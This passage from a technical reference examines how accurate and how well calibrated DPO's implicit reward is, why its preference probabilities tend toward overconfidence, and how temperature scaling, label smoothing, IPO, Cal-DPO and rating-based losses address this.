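| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit reward model | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Log-probabilities without a reference model | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit reward | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit reward | 54.5 | 29.9 |
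| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit reward model | 50.0 | 25.2 |

Both implicit rewards were only slightly better than guessing. The two Tulu models are the most comparable because they are built on the same language model, and the explicit one was 7 points more accurate on pairs. The comparison is still not controlled, because Zhou and Li used finished models with different training data, whereas Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs. Explicit rewards can also be inaccurate, as the last row shows. None of the implicit rewards in these studies came from a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger models.

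Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways and measured how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings. The two DPO models did so for 59% and 56% of prompts, about as often as the most accurate explicit model (58%). A reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, but would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four. The implicit rewards may have high consistency and low accuracy because they depend mainly on the response and only weakly on the prompt.

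A score based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ordinary log-probabilities, with less weight on later tokens and no reference model, did better than either implicit reward. Each prompt describes the kind of answer the user needs, so a capable language model should already assign a higher probability to the matching response. An implicit reward leaves out any part of that difference in probability that was already present in the reference model. This is only a likely explanation, because the models also differ in other ways.

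## When is the implicit preference probability overconfident?

The implicit preference probability is overconfident if labellers agree with the model's ranking less often than the probability implies, for example 70% of the time on pairs where the probability is 95%. This can happen even when the model ranks most pairs correctly.

### When the probabilities come out right

DPO minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. Over many labels, the average loss is

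$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives A 95% has a loss of 0.93, so exaggerating the preference this much gives a higher loss than expressing none. The correct margin is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that a reward model learns with this loss converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the true reward if some setting of the policy's parameters produces it, so the same result holds for DPO in that case. With enough labels and a flexible enough policy, the implicit preference probability is therefore calibrated on pairs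 like those in the training data.

The implicit preference probability can also be overconfident because the Bradley-Terry model gives every response a single reward, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. In a hypothetical example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, labellers prefer the first response to the second 99% of the time, the second to the third 75% of the time, and the third to the first 75% of the time. Matching the first two figures requires reward margins of 4.6 and 1.1. These add up to a margin of 5.7 for the first response over the third, which gives a probability of 0.997 when the true figure is 0.25. More data or a more flexible policy cannot correct this, because any policy's implicit rewards put the three responses in a single order.

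### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually give DPO only one label per pair, sometimes the majority vote of several labellers. Suppose the one label is for A in the pair where labellers prefer A 70% of the time. The table compares the loss on that label with the average loss over many labels.

| Margin for A | Probability for A | Loss on one label for A | Average loss over many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
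| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.80 |

With many labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, but with a single label for A, it keeps falling however large the margin gets. There is a 30% chance that the single label is for B instead, and training then pushes the margin towards minus infinity. If a model memorises one label for each of many such pairs and becomes 99% confident in all of them, a second labeller will agree with it only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$).

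Collecting a few more labels does not reliably prevent this. Three labels on this pair all agree 37% of the time, and five all agree 17% of the time. Whenever all the labels agree, the best-fitting margin is again infinite. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that the same problem occurs with near-ties. Even when labellers are evenly split, DPO treats the recorded winner as certain to be preferred, and the implicit margin tends to infinity whatever the value of beta.

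A model may avoid this by learning from similar pairs. If a hundred pairs differ in the same way and the model must give them all roughly the same margin, one label on each works much like a hundred labels on one pair. About 70 labels will favour one side and 30 the other, and the best shared margin is close to 0.85. The policy therefore has to be flexible enough to represent the true reward, but not so flexible that it memorises each label. Razin and colleagues' models fitted more than 99% of their training pairs. In Muldrew and colleagues' check, GPT-4 contradicted itself on up to a tenth of repeated judgements, so such a close fit probably includes some memorised noise.

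### Why the KL penalty stops working

DPO's derivation starts from an objective that penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, so one might expect the penalty to prevent extreme margins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show why it doesn't. If $m$ is the margin of A over B, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\;e^{-m/\beta}$$

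For a finite margin, beta controls how far the policy moves. With the correct margin of 0.85, a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by about 4,800, and a beta of 0.5 multiplies them by only 5.4. But if the margin is infinite, the best policy never writes B, whatever the value of beta. The penalty gets weaker as the observed preferences get closer to unanimous, and they are always unanimous when a pair has only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample.

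They confirmed this with a toy policy that chooses among three responses. The training data contained each pair once, with the first response beating both others and the second beating the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the first response at every penalty strength they tried, and ten repetitions gave almost identical results. They also report the reverse case, in which a response never wins and DPO drives its probability to zero. They expect this to be common in real data, because a dataset covers only a tiny part of possible responses and many of those it includes appear only once.

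An explicit reward model has the same loss and the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because developers regularise the reward model, which in practice is far from fitting the labels completely. Its rewards stay moderate, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Their alternative loss, IPO, sets a finite target for the margin.

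### What beta, early stopping and epochs do

Training always ends after a finite number of steps, so real margins are never infinite. A simplified calculation shows how fast they grow. Suppose the difference between the log-ratios of A and B is a single free parameter, and plain gradient descent trains it on one label for A. Each small step increases the margin by $\beta^2\sigma(-m)$ times the learning rate. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, and the margin starts at zero, then

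$$m+e^{m}-1=\beta^2 t$$

The margin reaches 0.85 when $\beta^2t$ is 2.2, reaches 3 after ten times as much training, and 5 after seventy times as much. Once the margin is large, doubling the training adds only about 0.7. Early stopping can therefore prevent the most extreme probabilities, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to limit overfitting.

Early stopping cannot make every probability correct, however. A pair that labellers prefer 95% of the time should have a margin of 2.9, but a single label on that pair looks the same as a single label on the 70% pair. In this calculation the two margins therefore stay equal throughout training, and any stopping point that suits one pair is wrong for the other. Only information from other pairs can distinguish them.

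Each further epoch, or pass through the training data, increases $t$ without adding any labels, so the model becomes more confident with no new evidence. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives some evidence that ranking can also suffer late in training. The study trained implicit and explicit reward models on Reddit summaries, with the pairs in the same order. The implicit reward's accuracy on validation pairs dropped at the last evaluation for all three model sizes and all four random seeds.

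A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model for a given margin, but it doesn't limit the margin itself. In the calculation above, a beta of 0.5 reaches any given margin 25 times sooner than a beta of 0.1 at the same learning rate. Real training differs because common optimisers rescale the steps and an update on one pair also affects others, but there is no reason to expect a larger beta to make the preference probabilities less extreme.

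The published advice to use a large beta is about the quality of the policy. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested DPO on a small set of puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger beta to train stably and avoid overfitting on familiar puzzles. Even with the best beta, the trained model did no better on unfamiliar puzzles than the model it started from. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) likewise concludes from theory that DPO needs a large beta to avoid overfitting to the learned reward, but that this introduces a strong bias.

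### When the policy cannot represent the true reward

So far the problem has been too few labels. A policy with limited flexibility can give wrong probabilities even with unlimited labels, and Gopalan and colleagues describe exactly which ones it gives. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ the number of labels on each pair. Write $p_r$ for the preference probability that a reward $r$ gives to that pair. With each pair's labels in their true proportions, DPO learns

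$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}^\beta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}\,\|\,p_{r}\big)$$

Here $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two distributions over a yes-or-no outcome, one with the true preference probability and one with the learned probability. If the true reward is in the set, every term can be zero at once, so the counts make no difference. Otherwise some errors are unavoidable, and they fall on the pairs with the fewest labels.

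The three-response example from the start of this reference shows how much the number of labels on each pair can matter. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's single parameter gives the responses implicit rewards of $a$, $-a$ and 0, so raising the first always lowers the second. The table shows the learned probabilities when nearly all labels are for one pair, and when all three pairs have the same number.

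| Preference | True | Mostly 1 and 3 | Mostly 1 and 2 | Mostly 2 and 3 | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Gopalan and colleagues use the case where most labels compare responses 1 and 3, in which DPO reverses the order of the best two responses. They note that labelling mostly 1 and 2 would put the best response first. But that reverses responses 1 and 3, and labelling mostly 2 and 3 produces an overconfident probability of 0.98 for a preference of 0.73. In each column with a dominant pair, the probability for that pair is correct, so a developer who tested the model only on the dominant kind of pair would miss these errors.

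This matters for active learning because an acquisition rule changes the counts. The choice of pairs affects only how quickly the probabilities become accurate if the policy can represent the true reward, but with a restricted policy it also changes the values they settle on. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the failure occurs even though the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so good coverage of the responses does not prevent it.

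It is hard to know how restricted a large language model is in this sense. The formula holds for any beta, but the rest of Gopalan and colleagues' analysis assumes a beta large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. A network that fits nearly all its training pairs can easily represent the labels it has seen. With few labels and a large model, memorising individual labels is probably a greater danger than limited flexibility, which should matter more as the labelled pairs become more numerous and varied.

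### New kinds of pairs

The loss does not directly constrain the margin on pairs outside the training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* warns that, with a restricted set of rewards, DPO can extrapolate aggressively and wrongly to responses it has not seen. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward was less accurate on unfamiliar data. They did not measure confidence, but the model became more overconfident unless its average confidence fell by as much as its accuracy.

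A model's confidence in its favoured response is never below one half, so if its accuracy is below one half, it is overconfident, whatever the scale of its rewards. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased short expressions of agreement and disagreement, the implicit rewards ranked about 2% of pairs correctly, which implies an average expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.48. That test was artificial, and the reward's reliance on particular tokens probably worsened the result. Their mathematics results are closer to ordinary use. After training on one set of problems, the implicit reward ranked only 51.5% of pairs from another set correctly, so margins well away from zero were unjustified on average.

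### Long responses

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so margins tend to be larger for longer responses. Suppose training has made each token of response A about 1% more likely and each token of response B about 1% less likely, so their log-ratios differ by about 0.02 per token. With a beta of 0.1 and responses of 100 tokens, the margin is 0.2 and the preference probability is 0.55. With responses of 1,000 tokens, the margin is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Both probabilities can be correct only if labellers choose A much more consistently when the responses are long. In real text, differences at some tokens offset those at others, so the margin usually grows more slowly with length.

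*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found signs of this overconfidence in existing DPO models. The researchers subtracted a length penalty to remove the bias towards long responses, but this had no effect on most of the DPO models because their log-ratios were so large. They warn that these results are noisy because they lacked the reference models for some of the DPO models. They use "calibration" to mean removing the effect of length, and did not test whether the probabilities are correct.

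### Disagreement among labellers

Labellers agree on some prompts and disagree on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO assumes the same amount of noise for every prompt. A flexible policy could still get the probabilities right by learning smaller margins where people disagree, if each pair had enough repeated labels. But when each pair has only one label, a pair's own data can't show whether labellers would disagree about it.

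Taking a majority vote also hides disagreement. If people prefer response A 70% of the time, the majority of five labellers will pick A 84% of the time. A model that learns the majority's choices perfectly will therefore give A a probability of 0.84, which is correct for another vote of five but overconfident for a single labeller.

Training on every individual label may not prevent overconfidence. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested explicit reward models on pairs that several people had judged. The models' reward differences were about as large on pairs where the judges disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even after training on every individual label. An implicit reward could behave differently, but it is trained with the same loss, and nothing in DPO's formula would make it more sensitive to disagreement.

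Random mistakes in the training labels have the opposite effect. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a preference of 95% appears as 86% in the data, and the best-fitting margin falls from 2.9 to 1.8. This can improve the calibration of a model that was already overconfident. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested an explicit reward model built on Llama2-7B-chat and trained on UltraFeedback, and found that its calibration error on RewardBench fell as label noise increased. The result suggests that the original model was overconfident, but adding noise is not a good remedy because it also makes the data less informative.

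### Measurements on held-out pairs

These arguments predict overconfidence but not its size for a typical DPO model. That could be measured with a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct predictions against the model's confidence, or with an ECE computed from the same data. A non-exhaustive literature search up to October 2026 found neither for DPO's implicit preference probabilities on held-out pairs. Muldrew and colleagues' histograms of margins are relevant, but they don't show how large the overconfidence is.

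Several studies measure the calibration of reward models other than DPO's implicit reward. The *N+ Implementation Details* study includes a calibration plot for its explicit reward models, but compares them with DPO only on accuracy and reward values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench for 32-billion-parameter reward models that output a probability for each quality rating. The error was 26.7% for the untrained baseline, which ranked 69.6% of pairs correctly, and 5.2% for the best trained version, which ranked 90.9% correctly. These errors come from ratings grouped as bad, normal or good, so they are not directly comparable with the calibration error of a pairwise probability.

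In the largest of these comparisons, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses. The researchers converted the four rewards into probabilities of being the best, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. More accurate models were generally better calibrated, but not always. The relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where the researchers suggest a small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer. They also prove that a model can be calibrated about which response is best and miscalibrated about pairs, or the reverse. A DPO model's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to its calibration, and a calibration test on groups of four would not show whether the model is calibrated on pairs.

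Other papers use "calibration" in a different sense. *Cal-DPO* (2024) uses it to mean making the implicit reward match the scale of a known true reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) applies a method for reducing overconfidence to a DPO model, but reports only answer-quality scores for that model. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a higher ECE for DPO than for its own method, especially among the most confident predictions. But it calculates this error from the confidence of verifiers and AI judges, so the figure does not measure the calibration of the implicit margin.

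The missing experiment would be easy to run. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, defines calibration for preference probabilities in a way that applies to DPO unchanged. Existing test sets contain the labels, and the probabilities can be computed from the trained policy and the reference model. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, the standard error of each bin's accuracy would be at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an error of the size these arguments suggest. The two responses in each pair should be in random order, because if the chosen one always came first, only a probability of 1 would count as calibrated.

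### Confidence in the model's own answers

There are more direct measurements of a different quantity, a language model's confidence that its own answer is correct. This confidence depends only on the policy's probabilities, so a model may assign 99% probability to Paris as the capital of France before DPO begins, when every implicit preference probability is still one half.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured answer confidence on seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice and classification questions, they divided the probability of the model's answer by the total probability of all the options. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates correct answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement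 learning; and DPO.

Besides the ECE, they report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
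| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes a model's confidence less reliable. The DPO model did worse than the SFT model on both calibration error and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Compared with the original model, its AUROC was slightly lower, but its calibration error improved, falling by more than a quarter. Almost all of that drop in AUROC came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average AUROC over the other six benchmarks hardly changed.

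The paper attributes the lower calibration error to DPO's higher accuracy, which would automatically narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. This explanation doesn't fit the two trivia benchmarks, where accuracy fell slightly but calibration error still dropped, from 0.255 to 0.172 on one and from 0.158 to 0.123 on the other. The original model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO affects a model that starts out well calibrated.

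*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tries to connect the two kinds of confidence. It argues that a larger margin always lowers DPO's loss, so a model that lacks the relevant facts can keep lowering its loss by making its favoured next token more probable. If its knowledge doesn't improve as well, its answers become more overconfident. But a model can also increase the margin by making the rejected response less likely, without becoming more confident in its own answer, so a large implicit margin doesn't necessarily mean overconfident answers.

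Xie and colleagues argue that DPO fits the probability that one response is preferred to another, not the probability of each answer, so the answer probabilities need not match how often the model is right. By the same argument, DPO's loss would calibrate the preference probabilities if it had enough labels. Poorly calibrated answer probabilities after DPO are therefore not evidence that the implicit preference probability is wrong.

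## Can its overconfidence be corrected?

Developers can correct overconfidence after training, by rescaling the finished model's margins, or during training, by changing the loss. Rescaling is simple and well understood, but in its usual form it doesn't change which pairs a certainty rule selects for labelling. Changing the loss can stop margins from growing without limit, though most published versions were designed to improve responses rather than make the probabilities accurate.

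### One temperature for every pair

Temperature scaling divides every margin $m$ by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(m/T)$$

Developers choose $T$ by minimising the log loss on held-out labelled pairs. Suppose a model gives many of these pairs a margin of 3, and so a probability of 95%, but labellers agree with its ranking on only 80% of them. The log loss is lowest when $\sigma(3/T)=0.8$, so $3/T=\ln 4=1.39$ and $T$ is about 2.2. The average loss on these pairs falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The same temperature lowers the probability for a margin of 1 from 73% to 61%, and for a margin of 6 from 99.8% to 94%.

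The margin is beta times a difference of log-ratios, so dividing it by a temperature of 2.2 has the same effect on the probabilities as computing them with a beta of 0.045 instead of 0.1. This doesn't change the policy or its responses.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the log loss has a single minimum over temperature, provided that the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting the temperature makes the model more confident. If each label has an 80% chance of matching the model's ranking, ten held-out pairs will all match 11% of the time. They suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 so that the correction can't increase the model's confidence.

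Estimating the temperature reliably takes more than ten labels. In the example with a margin of 3, sampling error could put the estimate anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.2 with 100 held-out labels. With 1,000 labels, the range narrows to about 1.9 to 2.4. Muldrew and colleagues' first round of active learning used only 128 labels, so even a rough estimate would have needed almost as many labels as the round itself.

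The held-out pairs must also resemble those on which the developer will use the temperature. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but an acquisition rule that picks pairs for their extreme margins breaks this assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a reward model's scores drift as reinforcement learning improves the policy, so a correction fitted earlier stops being valid. In active learning with DPO, the reward itself changes in every round. The old held-out labels remain true, so the developer can recompute the margins and refit the temperature, but the responses in those pairs will look less and less like the new policy's.

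Platt scaling and isotonic regression are more flexible corrections than temperature scaling. Platt scaling, from which Guo and colleagues say temperature scaling derives, fits a slope and an intercept, $\sigma(am+b)$. For preference pairs, the intercept has to be zero, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of $m$, and the two resulting probabilities add up to one only if $b=0$. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct large and small margins by different amounts. It gives pairs on the same step the same confidence, but never ranks a less certain pair above a more certain one.

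### Why the same pairs still go to the labeller

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the margins. For example, dividing margins of 6, 3 and 1 by a temperature of 2.2 gives 2.7, 1.4 and 0.5. A top-$k$ rule, which selects the $k$ pairs with the largest or the smallest preference certainty for labelling, therefore selects the same pairs before and after scaling. If the original order was a poor guide to which pairs are worth labelling, scaling does not improve it.

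The temperature matters when a rule uses the size of the probability. A developer who labels every pair whose confidence is below 75% would select pairs with margins below 1.1 before scaling and below 2.4 afterwards. Scaling also changes the relative weight of certainty in a rule that adds it to another score.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same limit in a related task, in which language models moderate content and pass their least confident decisions to a human reviewer. The general-purpose models needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 to correct their overconfidence. When each model passed half of its decisions to the reviewer, choosing the least confident ones did 7 to 14 percentage points better than choosing at random, depending on the model. Temperature scaling could not change these gains, which depended on how well confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones rather than on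 calibration error.

### Corrections that change the order

A correction changes which pairs are selected only if it treats some pairs differently from others. Suppose a pair of programming answers has a margin of 3 and a pair of poems has a margin of 4. If the temperatures fitted on held-out labels are 1.5 for programming and 4 for poetry, dividing each margin by its temperature gives 2 and 1, so the programming pair becomes the more certain one. The preferred response in each pair stays the same.

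*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a similar reason for separate corrections. The same reward can mean different things for a programming question and for creative writing, which a single fit cannot capture. Comparing pairs removes part of this problem, because any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels in the margin, but differences in scale remain. *BALAR* (2026) shows how much the scale can vary. It fitted temperatures to the answers of a language-model agent that asks questions before it decides, and all of them were above 1 on one dataset and below 1 on another. A temperature from the first dataset would have worsened the models' underconfidence on the second.

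Fitting a separate temperature for each of ten domains requires ten sets of held-out labels to reach the same precision in each. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) avoids fixed groups by training a small neural network to set a temperature for each prediction from the classifier's raw outputs. A preference pair has only one such output, the margin, so the network would also need information about the prompt or the responses to give two pairs with equal margins different temperatures. MallowsPO, a DPO variant that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, makes training depend on the prompt through a term for how dispersed preferences are.

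*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects for length and needs no labels. It estimates the average reward that a model gives to responses of each length and subtracts that average from each response's reward. Suppose one pair has a margin of 2 and responses of equal length, while another has a margin of 3 and a favoured response that is much longer. If length alone accounts for 2.5 of the second margin, the corrected margins are 2 and 0.5, so the first pair now has the larger margin. If length accounted for more than 3, the second margin would become negative, and the other response would have the higher corrected reward.

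The best version of the method raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 explicit reward models. On 46 DPO models, two versions gained 1.60 and 1.68 points. A simpler version also improved most of the DPO models, but it lowered the score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 71.5 to 49.9. All versions assume that length is unrelated to true quality, which would be wrong for prompts that ask for brief answers. The scores measure ranking accuracy. The probabilities could still be overconfident, because removing the effect of length doesn't put the margins on the right overall scale.

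### Label smoothing

Changes to the loss try to prevent extreme margins from forming. If a share $q$ of many labels favours response A, DPO's best margin for A is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives. With one label per pair, $q$ is 1 and the best margin is infinite. Label smoothing replaces the single label with a less extreme one:

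$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, and $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that the developer sets in advance. The loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a margin of 2.2 and a probability of 90%, however long training lasts.

This method is known as conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which credits it to Mitchell, derives it from a model in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are accidentally reversed. The exact loss for that model is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$, and conservative DPO minimises an upper bound on it. When a pair has a single label, the exact loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the limit on the margin comes from using the upper bound and not from assuming that some labels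 are wrong.

Smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount, however much labellers agree. A model that memorises its smoothed labels will be 90% confident both about a pair on which labellers split 70 to 30 and about one on which 99% of them agree. Where the model had enough similar pairs to learn the right probability, smoothing makes it underconfident, because a true preference of 70% becomes a target of 66%. Smoothing changes what the policy learns, so it can change how new pairs rank by certainty, but nothing in the loss makes the new ranking better.

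With several labels per pair, a developer could set a better target by replacing $1-\varepsilon$ with the share of labellers who preferred the chosen response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this use of conservative DPO as the standard way to include soft labels. Collecting the extra labels takes more work, however, and a share based on three or five votes is still very uncertain. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses single labels and estimates during training whether each one is correct, reversed or really a tie. This could prevent large margins on near-ties if the model can recognise those pairs.

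*Provably Robust DPO* cites work in which training an explicit reward model with the smoothed loss led to better performance than standard RLHF on noisy data. This is evidence that smoothing protects against bad labels, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities match labellers' choices.

### IPO

IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With $\ell_\theta$ again standing for a response's log-ratio, it is

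$$\Big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared loss gives the implicit margin a target of one half for every pair, whatever the value of beta. This restores the reference model's influence. With a beta of 0.1, a policy that reaches the target has about 150 times the reference model's odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one, whereas DPO's best policy would never write the rejected response. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that label smoothing also gives a finite target, so a developer doesn't need the squared loss.

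The logistic function turns a margin of one half into a probability of 62%, which is far too low for a pair on which nearly everyone agrees. When a pair has many labels and a true preference of $q$, the best IPO margin is $m = q-\tfrac12$. A true preference of 70% therefore gives a margin of 0.2, which the logistic function turns into 55%. The correct formula for this loss is $\tfrac12+m$, which gives 70%. But for a pair with one memorised label, the same formula gives 100%. IPO keeps the policy from moving too far, but it can't infer from a single label how much people disagree.

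IPO has not been clearly better than DPO. In *Cal-DPO*'s comparisons, which GPT-4 judged, the two had average win rates of 64.3% and 64.4% on Reddit summaries, but IPO did worse on dialogue, at 59.2% against 64.3%. IPO can also be hard to tune. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained good results with it only after dividing by length, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.8 and cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value.

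### Cal-DPO

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the probability of the chosen response can fall during training as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. *Cal-DPO* tries to prevent this by adding a target for each response:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)+\Big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\ell_\theta(y_l)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

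The Cal-DPO paper calls a model calibrated if each log-ratio equals the true reward divided by beta. It contrasts this with the usual meaning, that confidence matches how often predictions are correct. The true rewards are unknown when the data consist only of comparisons, so Cal-DPO assumes a reward of one half for every chosen response and minus one half for every rejected one. The targets are therefore the same whether the chosen response was much better or only slightly better.

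With a beta of 0.1, Cal-DPO's squared terms pull the difference of log-ratios towards 10. At that difference, the preference probability is 99.995% under Cal-DPO's own formula, which leaves out beta, and 73% under DPO's, which multiplies the difference by beta to give a margin of 1. Neither probability is based on how often labellers agree.

The table applies DPO's formula to the four losses in two cases. In the first, a pair has a single label, which is for response A. In the second, a pair has many labels, and 70% of them are for A. Both cases assume that the model can fit each pair separately.

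| Loss | Best margin, one label | Probability | Best margin, 70% of many labels | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Cal-DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

When labels are plentiful, only DPO gives the correct probability. The other losses give underconfident probabilities, which a developer could partly correct with a temperature below 1. Their advantage is that they limit overconfidence when labels are scarce.

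Cal-DPO improved the policy. A version of Zephyr-7B trained with it on UltraFeedback solved 34.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 21.8% when trained with DPO and 28.1% before preference training. Cal-DPO's average win rate was 3 points higher than DPO's on Reddit summaries and 5 points higher on dialogue. It also kept the rewards of chosen responses positive, whereas under DPO they fell below zero.

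### Using ratings as well as choices

Ratings can supply what a single choice lacks, which is how much better one response is. Viano and colleagues study pairs that come with a rating gap $g$, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Their first method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the gap inside DPO's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. The best margin is now $\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g$, which is still infinite for a pair with only one label. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ were both 0.1, so a rating gap $g$ of 2 adds 2 to the margin. A pair with a true preference of 70% would then have an apparent probability of about 95%. To recover the true preference, a developer has to subtract the rating term, which is possible only if the new pair also has ratings.

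Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) had earlier proposed a loss of the same form in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. It requires the chosen response to win by an amount that grows with the difference in scores. They tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Their method produced all the models with the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference model with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500 pairs. The drawback for calibration is that the offset further raises the margins of the clearest pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also sets a separate target for each pair, but adjusts it during training and compares the effect to label smoothing.

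Viano and colleagues' second method, RIPO, subtracts the same multiple of the gap inside IPO's squared loss, so its target is finite: one half plus that multiple. Their third method, ML-RDPO, also gives a finite margin. It treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward difference, with variance $V$:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(g-m)^2}{2V}$$

At the value they used, $V = 0.01$, the best margin is almost exactly the rating gap. Near-ties therefore get smaller margins than clear wins, even with one label per pair, so this method could improve the order of pairs as well as their scale. The probabilities are correct only if a rating gap of 1 corresponds to log-odds of 1. This is not guaranteed for scores such as GPT-4's in UltraFeedback, but a temperature fitted on held-out choices could convert rating gaps to log-odds.

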